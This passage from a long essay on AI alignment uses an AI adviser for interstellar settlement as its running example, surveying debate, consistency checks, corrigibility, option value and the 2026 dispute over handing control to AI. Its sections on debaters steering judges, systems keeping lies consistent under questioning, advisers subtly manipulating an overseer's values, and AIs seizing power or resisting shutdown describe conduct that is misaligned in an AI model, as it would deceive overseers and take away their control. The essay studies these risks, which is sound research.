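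A penalty for slow answers has a similar weakness. Suppose a thief rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and decides only later whether to steal it. A reporter penalized for slow answers can say "in the room" as soon as it is clear that people will believe the diamond is there, before the thief has decided.

Some encouraging signs suggest that the knowledge is at least present in the model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are right, and that researchers can, without telling the model which statements are true, find patterns in its internal activity that track the truth. The same paper proposes training a model on judgements from weaker and stronger evaluators, each labelled with how good the evaluator was. Developers would then ask the trained model for the answer that would satisfy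 an ideal evaluator.

This is sensible for facts, since better evaluators make fewer mistakes and the trend points towards the truth. It is less clear that values have a trend to follow. If evaluators with a day to think accept the digital society and evaluators with a month reject it, someone still has to decide what an ideal evaluator would be like.

Overseers may also look for signs of trouble in a model's written reasoning, but the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

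### Checking for consistency

Comparing a reporter's answers may reveal that it is reporting what people would believe. Christiano and colleagues imagine two nearly identical plans, except that the tampering is obvious in one video and invisible in the other. If the reporter mentions tampering only where a person could see it, it is probably simulating a person. Checking many random groups of plans would make it hard to keep false answers consistent, and answering truthfully might become the easiest way to pass. But they object that a capable reporter could learn to make its false answers look consistent.

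This check is useful for the facts about the settlement ships. If an adviser predicts a 5% chance of engine failure when asked about safety but uses 15% when working out how many spare parts to pack, we can tell that at least one figure is wrong without knowing the true rate.

Consistency works less well as a test of claims about the overseer's values. An adviser that wrongly modelled its overseer as a strict utilitarian would give consistent answers, because strict utilitarianism is a consistent theory. An adviser that understood its overseer might fail the test, because real people often hold contradictory values. An accurate model of such a person might approve of copying minds when asked about freedom but object when asked about voting. Training that penalised every inconsistency would push the adviser towards treating the overseer's values as more consistent than they are.

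Inconsistent answers can still be informative if people look into the cause. If the adviser answers differently when the same launch is described in two ways, either the adviser has been careless or the overseer has no settled view. Asking the overseer about both descriptions may show which.

### Debate

In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge decides who is right. The judge can be much weaker than the debaters, because they narrow the dispute to something the judge can check. Suppose a proof has 1,024 steps, one of which is false. The debater arguing that the proof is wrong says which half contains the error, then which half of that half, and after 10 rounds the judge has a single step to check.

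*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that, in theory, debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE if the number of rounds can grow as a fixed power of the size of the problem. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it took.

The method fails if the critic can't find the error either. A dishonest debater might say that a huge number is prime, divide the possible factors into 100 ranges and claim, for each range, that it contains no factor. If the number is the product of two large primes, one of those 100 claims is false, but finding it would mean factoring the number. A critic who guesses has a 1% chance of picking the right range. Researchers call an argument like this an *obfuscated argument*.

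To deal with this, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) turns the critic into an estimator, who gives each claim a probability instead of having to pick out the false one. An estimator who knows that one of the 100 claims is wrong could give each of them 99%. The dishonest debater can't do any better, because they don't know which claim is false. The proof relies on neither side being able to feasibly tell the false claim from the true ones. In the paper's idealised version, if a debater splits a claim into 100 parts and then obfuscates again in the next round, the estimator's probability is off by at most 1 in 10,000.

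This is an improvement for questions whose right answer the debaters can calculate. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* doubts that those are the main questions, arguing that an AI system's advantage over people will often come from having learned facts about the world that people have not. For example, an AI adviser that had learned from millions of examples how small societies collapse could hardly break that knowledge into steps for a judge to check.

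Experiments give debate some support, but their results differ. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that debate helped humans correct their judgments but didn't help weaker AI models do so, using questions chosen so that the judges couldn't already know the answers. This supports using debate to help human overseers, but not replacing them with cheaper models. However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped weaker AI judges with the narrower task of grading a stronger model's answer. It also cites a comparison of four oversight games, in which debate did best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system. Success fell in every game as the system got stronger.

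Debate helps less with questions of value. A critic can't point to a false step in "The digital society deserves a score of 100". The debaters could break it into claims about how happy, free and human the inhabitants would be, and the judge might check each claim, but the judge would still have to decide how much each should count. The debate could still help by informing the judge, as long as it doesn't also push them towards one side.

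An agent could easily sway its overseer's verdict by how it describes the possible outcomes. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can steer a judge by how they frame evidence, even if everything they say is true. An overseer who hears a lot about the 70% chance of a vast new society may reach a different verdict from one who hears a lot about the 30% chance of collapse.

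Most debate experiments have used questions with verifiable answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) instead used subjective questions, including moral ones such as whether duty should come before retributive justice. The debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the side they already favoured. This might help the true answer win a factual debate if the models' beliefs are usually right, but it would bias a debate about whether to value human continuity towards whatever the models already preferred.

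### Asking AI systems to review the plan

Overseers can also have AI systems review a plan and say which parts a careful expert would object to. This works only if the reviewers can predict expert judgement on questions where nobody can look up the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested that ability on proposals for AI safety research, whose value may depend on risks from systems that don't exist yet.

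Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then measured how often one researcher's preference between two proposals for the same research question matched the preferences of the other pair.

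| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgements | 53% | 49% |

Overall, the researchers agreed about as often as they would have by chance, and discussion did not change that. But after the discussions, those who said they were very confident agreed with the others much more often, 68% of the time. That figure comes from only 65 comparisons, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

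To build the test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that a researcher scored at least two points apart and was very confident about after discussion. That left 92 pairs, and they estimate that experts agree on these 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choices on 60% of the pairs. Every other leading model scored within the range that guessing could produce. Each model's score has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten percentage points, so the test gives little evidence of which of the others is better. Two of them, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored near chance although they were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

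Some of the models' mistakes had nothing to do with the quality of the research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models that changed most tended to score worst, so in this case a consistency check did identify poor judges.

Baig and colleagues also found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Removing that question from 18 pairs raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. Showing the models examples of the researchers' preferences helped some of them, but the models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked. An adviser that learned about its overseer this way might do well on next month's research proposals but have learned nothing that helps with the settlement ships.

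Several facts limit what we can conclude from the low scores. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it had more time to think, and it reached 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. A commenter on *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The human benchmark is an estimate, and a stricter calculation gives 83%, though on only 50 of the pairs.

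Because agreement with people is the only available standard, it is hard to tell which results reflect facts and which reflect values. Many of the researchers' disagreements were about whether a technique would work, which an experiment might one day show. Some came from misreading a proposal. Others may have reflected different views of what was worth studying, which no experiment would resolve. Baig and colleagues reasonably removed most of the disputed pairs, because a test needs an answer key. But those pairs most resemble a decision about digital minds, where experts might never agree on the right answer.

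### Acting on a guess about what someone wants

If no check can confirm the adviser's *q*, developers can limit what the adviser does with that guess. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the model, describes such a rule. The model uses context to fill in routine gaps in its instructions and asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. If the user doesn't reply, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate, but "waits for your input on consequential decisions". This is the company's description of its product, not a measurement of how reliably the model behaves this way.

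Under such a rule, the adviser would wait for an answer about the settlement ships even at a *q* of 0.95, where launching scores well above waiting under the earlier formula. The formula also supports asking once that is an option. With a reliable answer from the overseer, the adviser can launch if the overseer endorses total welfare and wait otherwise, so asking has an expected value of 67*q* + 40(1 − *q*).

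| Confidence in total welfare | Best choice without asking | Asking first | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 40 (wait) | 58.9 | 18.9 |
| 0.80 | 46 (launch) | 61.6 | 15.6 |
| 0.95 | 61.75 (launch) | 65.65 | 3.9 |

An overconfident adviser will underestimate the gain from asking. If its true success rate on such questions is 80% and it believes the rate is 99%, it will expect a gain of less than 1 point instead of 15.6, and may decide that the question isn't worth the overseer's time. This is a good reason to base the rule on the size of the decision rather than on the adviser's confidence.

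The overseer will answer with what they think today, which may differ from what they would endorse on reflection. Suppose the adviser predicts that fifty years of study would turn its overseer from a defender of human continuity into an enthusiast for digital life. Developers could forbid the adviser to act on conclusions the overseer has not reached. The adviser would then sometimes have to follow a view it expects the overseer to abandon. But it could no longer justify a launch by choosing the conditions under which the overseer is imagined to reflect, and it could still tell the overseer about its prediction and the arguments behind it.

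## Whether human control and reversible choices can replace evaluation

An AI adviser that waits for its overseer's answer leaves the big decisions to people. Some researchers hope that this removes the need for AI systems to judge the far future. If a system keeps people in control and their options open, nobody has to teach it what a good civilisation would look like in a million years, because people can work that out later. But someone still has to define what staying in control means when the adviser is very persuasive, and determine which choices people could reverse.

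### The valet and the billionaire

*Corrigibility* is an AI system's disposition to help its users while keeping them informed, in control and able to correct it. Paul Christiano relies on it to keep his proposed AI assistants safe as they become more capable. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) tests the idea using the example of a human servant.

An ageing billionaire wants to look through the family albums before dividing his money among his grandnephews in his will. He won't have time to see them all, so his valet could change the will just by putting good pictures of one grandnephew on top, which would plainly be manipulation. A better valet would bring a representative selection, or ask what the billionaire wants to base his decision on and choose pictures relevant to that.

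Keeping the billionaire in control gets harder if he says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it if gently coaxed. Or the billionaire may be going senile and want to decide as he would have in his prime, but be wrong about what he was like then. To keep him in control, the valet has to choose whether to follow what he wants now, what he would have wanted in his prime, or what he thinks he would have wanted then.

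Then the billionaire decides to give his money to charity instead. He has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, so he asks the valet to teach him. The results in this table are invented, but each lesson could be entirely truthful.

| What the valet explains first | What the billionaire ends up funding |
|---|---|
| The cost of saving a life in different countries | Bednets against malaria |
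| How much charities spend on administration | A small charity run by volunteers |
| Conditions on factory farms | A campaign for animal welfare |
| The story of a sick child from his home town | The town's hospital |

All four choices fit the billionaire's vague values, and after any of them he would say that he had made up his own mind. Armstrong's argument from such cases runs roughly as follows:

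1. An AI system could plausibly learn to avoid a list of bad methods, such as lies, threats, emotional abuse and slanted information.
2. A very persuasive system could lead a person to the same conclusion by acceptable methods, such as a gentle and enjoyable one-hour conversation.
3. So avoiding every method on the list doesn't keep the person in control.
4. Control therefore has to depend on the result. We have to compare what the person ends up doing, believing and valuing with where they ideally ought to end up.
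5. A system can't make that comparison without working out the person's true values.
6. A system that had worked them out could simply act on them, so corrigibility would add little.

Armstrong allows some flexibility in the fifth step. The system might aim for a range of acceptable results, or have identified only what the right answer depends on, such as the unseen contents of a locked safe. He thinks it would still have to do almost all the work of establishing what people value. If he is right, leaving the launch decision to the government doesn't spare the settlement adviser from judging a digital society, because how it briefs the government may determine the decision.

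His conclusion applies to powerful systems that make long-term decisions. For more modest systems, he was working on partial safeguards, which he compares to training wheels. These include removing a system's incentive to sway people, training it to give accurate and informative answers, and having rival systems reveal a plan's hidden faults.

### Asking what the helper is trying to do

The fourth step assumes that control must depend on either the helper's methods or the result. In the discussion under Armstrong's post, Christiano and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah proposed that it could instead depend on the helper's motives.

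Suppose an AI system talks to Christiano to make him value something, X, without his noticing. If asked beforehand whether he wanted this, he would have said no, even if the conversation was pleasant. He can also ask the system what it is trying to achieve. If it says it is trying to make him value X, he can tell it to stop, and a corrigible system will.

The system could lie, but it would have to keep the lie consistent with its answers to other questions. Christiano considers this a much more brazen failure than being a little too persuasive. Enough questioning should therefore show whether the system is behaving corrigibly or maintaining an elaborate set of lies, with no unclear cases in between. He admits that nobody has defined corrigibility precisely or knows how to train a system to be corrigible.

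In the charity case, Shah considers the valet corrigible if he steers the billionaire towards administrative costs because the billionaire is very frugal, but not if he does so because those costs make charities easier for the valet to compare. Ideally the valet would describe every approach that might persuade the billionaire and ask him which one he would endorse. Shah concedes that researchers have no good definition of an AI system's motives and no good test for them, but he thinks they can make progress on both.

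Armstrong called Christiano's version better than any he had seen, but thought it didn't help much in the charity case, where the valet has to work out what the billionaire prefers. He also thought true answers can mislead. For example, a manipulative valet, asked what he was doing, could say he was helping his employer write his will as well as he could.

Christiano and Shah seem to have found a gap in the argument, since people can tell a teacher from a con artist without knowing what the pupil should end up believing. But an honest teacher still has to start with some lesson, and four valets with equally good motives could produce the four different results in the table.

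### How small errors could build up

Wei Dai, who also worries that rapid change could corrupt human judgement, developed this point in the same discussion. In his example, an AI system openly tells Christiano he probably ought to value X and offers to go through the main arguments for and against. The system is completely honest, but its understanding of moral philosophy slightly overweights certain kinds of argument, and its efforts to be clear make those arguments very convincing. Christiano could ask as many questions as he liked, find nothing wrong and still adopt a mistaken value.

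Christiano hopes that corrigibility has a *basin of attraction*, meaning that a roughly corrigible system will tend to become more corrigible. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, an account of his work that he endorsed, compares this to extreme caution, since an assistant that is very careful about whether it is helping will want to learn about more ways it might fail to help.

Dai asked whether the system should follow the user's original wishes or their current ones. If it follows the original wishes, nothing corrects it once it has talked the user into a mistake. If it follows the current wishes, its errors tend to be corrected, but it can change what they are corrected toward by influencing the user. Christiano chose the current wishes and accepted that the system can change them. He wants the system to influence people's values only in ways they want.

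Dai replied that small errors in the system's model of what people want could compound. Suppose each conversation shifts someone's values by one unit. As in Greaves's random walks, shifts in random directions would typically leave them only about 80 units from where they started after 10,000 conversations. If the shifts all went the same way, the distance would be 10,000. Armstrong thinks his safeguards could at best turn deliberate manipulation into a random walk. The bias of Dai's honest adviser could push in the same direction every time, even though the adviser isn't manipulating anyone.

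Many users also have little idea how they want their values to change, so the system's default behavior may determine this. Christiano answered that he was promising only to leave people no worse off than if they had reflected in the normal way, not to prevent moral mistakes. He thought it plausible that changes in work, schooling, family life and religion over the past few centuries had already caused more unendorsed change in people's values than AI will. Dai expects a much larger effect from AI, because most conversations between people may eventually pass through AI systems.

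Christiano and Dai agreed that corrigibility doesn't solve the open problems of preventing value drift and helping people with moral questions, but Dai considered these problems more urgent than Christiano did. He wanted AI systems to be at least as good at moral philosophy as they are at science and persuasion. Christiano himself expects that AI may be better at tasks with rapid feedback, which judging the far future lacks.

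### Good behaviour at one level of power

A government might plan to watch its adviser handle small decisions and gradually trust it with larger ones. Armstrong argues in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* that this establishes less than it seems to, because a system is nearly always aligned only for certain tasks and at certain levels of power. A spam filter does what we want as long as it can't influence who sends or receives messages. If it could, it might reduce spam by discouraging people from writing to each other.

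Armstrong writes A[n] for the *n*th version of a system, T[n] for its tasks and P[n] for the courses of action open to it. If A[n] is aligned on T[n] using P[n], developers can probably ensure that the next version, A[n+1], is also aligned on T[n] using P[n]. But they built the new version to do more, so they need to know whether it is aligned on T[n+1] using P[n+1].

For example, an adviser might schedule engine tests for years without drawing a complaint. If the government then asks it to draft the charter and lets it negotiate with the settlers, its record covers neither the new task nor the new power.

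Context also matters within a single task. Armstrong asks whether an AI driver taking a virtuous person to an important meeting may run over a pigeon. Perhaps it may in a city with too many pigeons, but it should not if the bird is the last male passenger pigeon. A system with information about only its own part of a job can't distinguish these cases, and explaining every possible trade-off to it would be about as hard as specifying human values.

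### Motives about actions

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith found some comfort in the fact that good behaviour depends on the situation. An AI system has to be corrigible only in the situations it actually meets, and people can limit those by restricting what it can do.

Carlsmith was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are pessimistic partly because they think a superintelligent system with slightly wrong goals would pursue those goals so hard that the resulting world would be worthless to us. Carlsmith accepts this for systems that try to bring about their own favourite long-term outcome. He adds that even a system with perfect long-term goals would have a reason to take over the world, since it could then do more good. He therefore prefers systems that follow instructions and turn down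 opportunities to resist shutdown or seize power.

Such a system needs motives about actions more than about long-term outcomes. For example, it checks whether an action involves lying and, if so, doesn't take it. It refuses to lie now even if this will predictably lead it to tell five lies later. A system aiming to minimise its total number of lies would lie now to avoid the five. For the same reason, an instruction-following system can let people switch it off, even though it will follow no instructions afterwards.

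Carlsmith argues that motives of this kind can be somewhat wrong without causing disaster. Image classifiers recognise cats differently from us, and some altered pictures fool them but not us, yet they work well enough for many purposes. Similarly, a system might have learned "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout its training but differs in some unusual cases. This would be catastrophic only if those cases came up and the system then did something terrible.

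An adviser with these motives wouldn't trick the government into launching, however valuable it thought a digital society would be. But people will also ask AI systems to pursue long-term results. An AI told to "write the charter that will give the settlers the best future" would have to forecast what different charters would lead to and judge which outcome is best.

Such requests can also give the system a reason to act against its other motives, such as honesty. Suppose an adviser scores launching at 67 and waiting at 40, and can get the launch approved only by lying. A penalty of more than 27 points for lying will keep it honest. If it scored the digital society at 10,000 instead of 100, launching would score 6,997, and the penalty would have to be more than 6,957. But with a penalty of 7,000, even a 1% risk of saying something that counts as a lie would lower the expected score by 70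 points, and the adviser might refuse to give any advice. Carlsmith thinks absolute prohibitions are probably a mistake and that developers will have to find a balance.

A system that won't lie may also find another way to achieve its goal, such as giving an accurate but very moving description of the settlers' children. Researchers call this the *nearest unblocked neighbour* problem, and it closely resembles the second step of Armstrong's argument. A system could also build a second system that lies on its behalf, or its concept of lying could split into several concepts when its model of the world changes.

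Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic and spoke only for himself, takes these problems seriously. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares, but he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human systems with strange motives to refuse power.

### What it is worth to decide later

Perhaps neither the adviser nor the government needs to judge a digital society yet. *Option value* is the extra value of being able to choose later, after learning more, instead of committing now.

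Suppose the government can launch now, or wait for one period and then choose again. As before, a launch has a 0.7 chance of producing a digital society, worth 100, and a 0.3 chance of collapse, worth −10, so launching now is worth 67. Let 40 be the value of never launching. If the government would learn for certain during the wait how a launch would turn out, it would launch in the good case and stay at home in the bad one. Waiting is then worth

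0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82,

and the option value is 82 − 67 = 15.

Real studies are less reliable. Suppose the government's experts are right 80% of the time, whether a launch would succeed or fail. The probability that they approve a launch that would succeed is then 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and the probability that they approve one that would fail is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The government stays at home the other 38% of the time. The expected value of waiting is 0.56 × 100 + 0.06 × (−10) + 0.38 × 40 = 70.6.

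| Accuracy of what the government learns | Value of waiting, then choosing | Option value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 82 | 15 |
| 90% | 76.3 | 9.3 |
| 80% | 70.6 | 3.6 |
| 60% | 67 | 0 |

If the experts are right less than about 74% of the time, the option to wait is worth nothing, because the government should launch regardless of what they say. Someone who values the continuity of human life, and would refuse to launch regardless of the forecast, gains from waiting only if they might change their mind about what is valuable.

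These calculations depend on someone being able to score the outcomes later. Keeping options open postpones the evaluation and leaves it to people who may be better able to make it. The delay helps little if those people understand digital minds no better than we do, or if an AI system has meanwhile persuaded them to accept the moral theory it promotes.

### Deciding what is reversible

Judging whether a choice is reversible requires a forecast. Sending a ship with enough fuel to return is reversible only if its passengers will agree to come back when Earth calls. A charter may allow amendments, but the first settlers may never pass any if they control the votes and benefit from the original rules. Publishing the engine designs is a small step, but nobody can undo it. Even waiting may be irreversible if a rival claims the nearest stars first.

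Plaut prefers the word "irreparable", because people can adequately repair some things that they can't undo. The owner of a broken vase can't unbreak it but may be happy with a new one. Applying this definition requires a value judgment as well as a forecast, because people have to decide whether a replacement is good enough. If a settlement lost its language and later generations revived it from recordings, people could disagree about whether the revival repaired the loss.

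An agent can't discover by trial and error which actions are irreparable. Plaut illustrates this with a problem called Heaven or Hell, in which one action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the other to 0 forever. The agent can't tell them apart beforehand, and once it has tried one, it can't undo the choice.

Plaut proposes that an agent ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar. He and his colleagues proved that an agent can do nearly as well as a mentor while asking less and less often, even when some errors are irreparable. The proof assumes that lessons from one situation carry over to similar ones and that the agent can measure similarity perfectly. It also requires a mentor who knows what to do, and no one has experience with some future decisions, such as how to settle another star. In a version without a mentor, the agent can always fall back on a safe action with a payoff of 0,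 but a government has no such action if waiting carries its own risks.

Recognising an unfamiliar situation is also difficult. When Plaut's team let the CoinRun player ask for help, several sophisticated methods for detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random. Two simple methods did better, but Plaut calls even the best results moderate.

Results with language models were more encouraging. The team gave 12 models 144 tasks that involved software tools, and told them to quit if they couldn't rule out harm or needed more information. On a scale from 0 to 3, average safety rose by 0.40 and average helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The experiment didn't show whether the safety gain came from the option to quit or just from the reminder to be careful.

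### The long reflection and delayed settlement

In his book *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes keeping humanity's options open on a much larger scale. He suggests that we first reduce the risk of destroying ourselves to a low level, and then take as long as we need to work out what kind of future would be best, a period he calls the *long reflection*. Humanity could do new things before finishing it, but would need to be confident in the broad shape of its aims before each step that might be irreversible, such as launching the settlement ships.

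Forethought's suggestion that humanity might delay widespread space settlement fits this plan, but someone would have to enforce the delay. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bars countries from claiming the Moon and other celestial bodies, but it didn't create an authority that could stop a launch. Governments might agree on a ban that lapses after 50 years unless they renew it, or require broad international approval for every ship. They could also allow settlement only within the solar system, where Earth could still send help.

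Human controllers would have to stop an interstellar ship before it left, because a later ship might not catch it in time. Suppose a ship leaves at 10% of the speed of light and another follows ten years later at 11%. The second ship would need 100 years to close the gap of one light year, but the first would reach Proxima Centauri 42 years after its own launch. An authority able to prevent every launch for thousands of years would also be very powerful, and could itself become a form of lock-in.

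Waiting also reduces the resources we could eventually reach. Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe puts about one five-billionth of them out of reach every year. Over a thousand years, that would be about 4,000 of the 20 billion galaxies now within reach. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste" that utilitarians should still put safety before speed. He calculated that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

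A disaster at home is a more serious risk of waiting. In the two-period example, even perfect information is worth waiting for only if the chance of collapse during the wait is below about 16%. If the risk is 1% a century, the government can wait up to about 1,800 years, but at 10% a century it can wait only about 170. If what it learns is only 80% accurate, those limits fall to about 450 and 43 years. People who hope to join a digital society themselves may have even less time.

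### Competition

Even if every country would prefer a long delay, each may be tempted to launch. Suppose the outcome is worth 80 points to each of two countries if both wait and 50 if both launch. If only one launches, the outcome is worth 90 to that country and 20 to the other. Launching is better for each country whatever the other does, so both launch and end up with 50. A treaty could prevent this if the penalty for breaking it exceeded 10 points, because neither country would then gain by launching while the other waited.

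AI companies describe a similar problem. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly believe they can't safely slow the race on their own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow down together. But in an interview covered in NDTV Profit's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, he also warns that going too slowly would leave the wrong people in charge of the technology.

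The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate* asks whether a slowdown in the United States would be credible if China didn't accept similar limits. It also reports that OpenAI temporarily slowed its own work and paused its largest planned training run of one kind after security incidents. So some restraint is possible without a treaty, though a temporary pause is much easier than leaving other star systems untouched for a thousand years.

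Competition can also weaken human control without anyone deciding to give it up. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gives an example in *The Silent Consensus*, an OpenAI essay that presents only his own views. He imagines a firm whose AI systems do research, negotiate contracts and allocate money better than people can. If human involvement only slows the firm down, its managers have a strong reason to let the AI systems run it. If this happened across the whole economy, people could lose their central place in it. Ball calls the widespread but mostly unspoken expectation of such a future the "silent consensus".

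### The dispute of November 2026

Later that year, the heads of several AI companies argued in public about whether people should give up control on purpose. On 25 November, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Her unnamed sources said some employees thought people would do this, and in many cases should.

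The case for letting AI take charge, as Mills describes it, starts with self-driving cars. Once statistics show they are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. By the same argument, if AI could prevent disasters or cure diseases better than anyone, refusing to let it take charge would be irrational or even unethical. Mills cites a February interview in which Amodei favoured handing "life-critical" decisions to AI. She also reports his view that people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

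Other executives had opposed a handover without naming Anthropic. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that losing all control over the future in exchange for a cure for cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

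Amodei replied the same day in a post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces. He called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have long claimed it makes better and faster decisions than democracy, and that even if that were true, it wouldn't justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He said the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI.

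Amodei distinguished governing society from completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He described his view of automating tasks as mixed. He thought it could save many lives, but that society might need to limit how far AI systems build their own successors, and to slow some uses so that workers have time to adapt. He said that other companies held much the same views and sold similar products, and accused some of their leaders of repeating slogans about human control. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans.

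Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Axios stood by its story and suggests that the two sides may be closer than they sound. Altman and Amodei have both called a handover a terrible idea, and both run companies that automate increasingly complex work. In his post, Amodei defended his earlier remarks on autonomous weapons but didn't mention his remark about life-critical decisions. That remark is compatible with his distinction if he meant decisions like when a car should brake. Mills's sources may also have accurately described what some of Amodei's employees think, whatever his own view is.

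Governing is hard to distinguish from completing a task in the case of the settlement ships. Drafting a charter is a task, but a permanent charter governs everyone who lives under it. Self-driving cars are also a poor comparison here, because they can build up a safety record over millions of journeys, each with a result that people can check within hours. An AI system that recommends a charter for the next ten thousand years can't build up such a record.

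In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that AI companies have no good alternative to handing control to AI. Boaz Barak has proposed using AI systems to monitor other AIs so that people stay in control. Mowshowitz replies that this would require limiting the pace of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to do. The only better plan Mowshowitz knows of is not to build superintelligent AI.

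People could also lose control while keeping the final say. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within 5 to 20 years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. A government in that position could still refuse to launch the ships, but it would depend on its AI adviser to explain what it was refusing.
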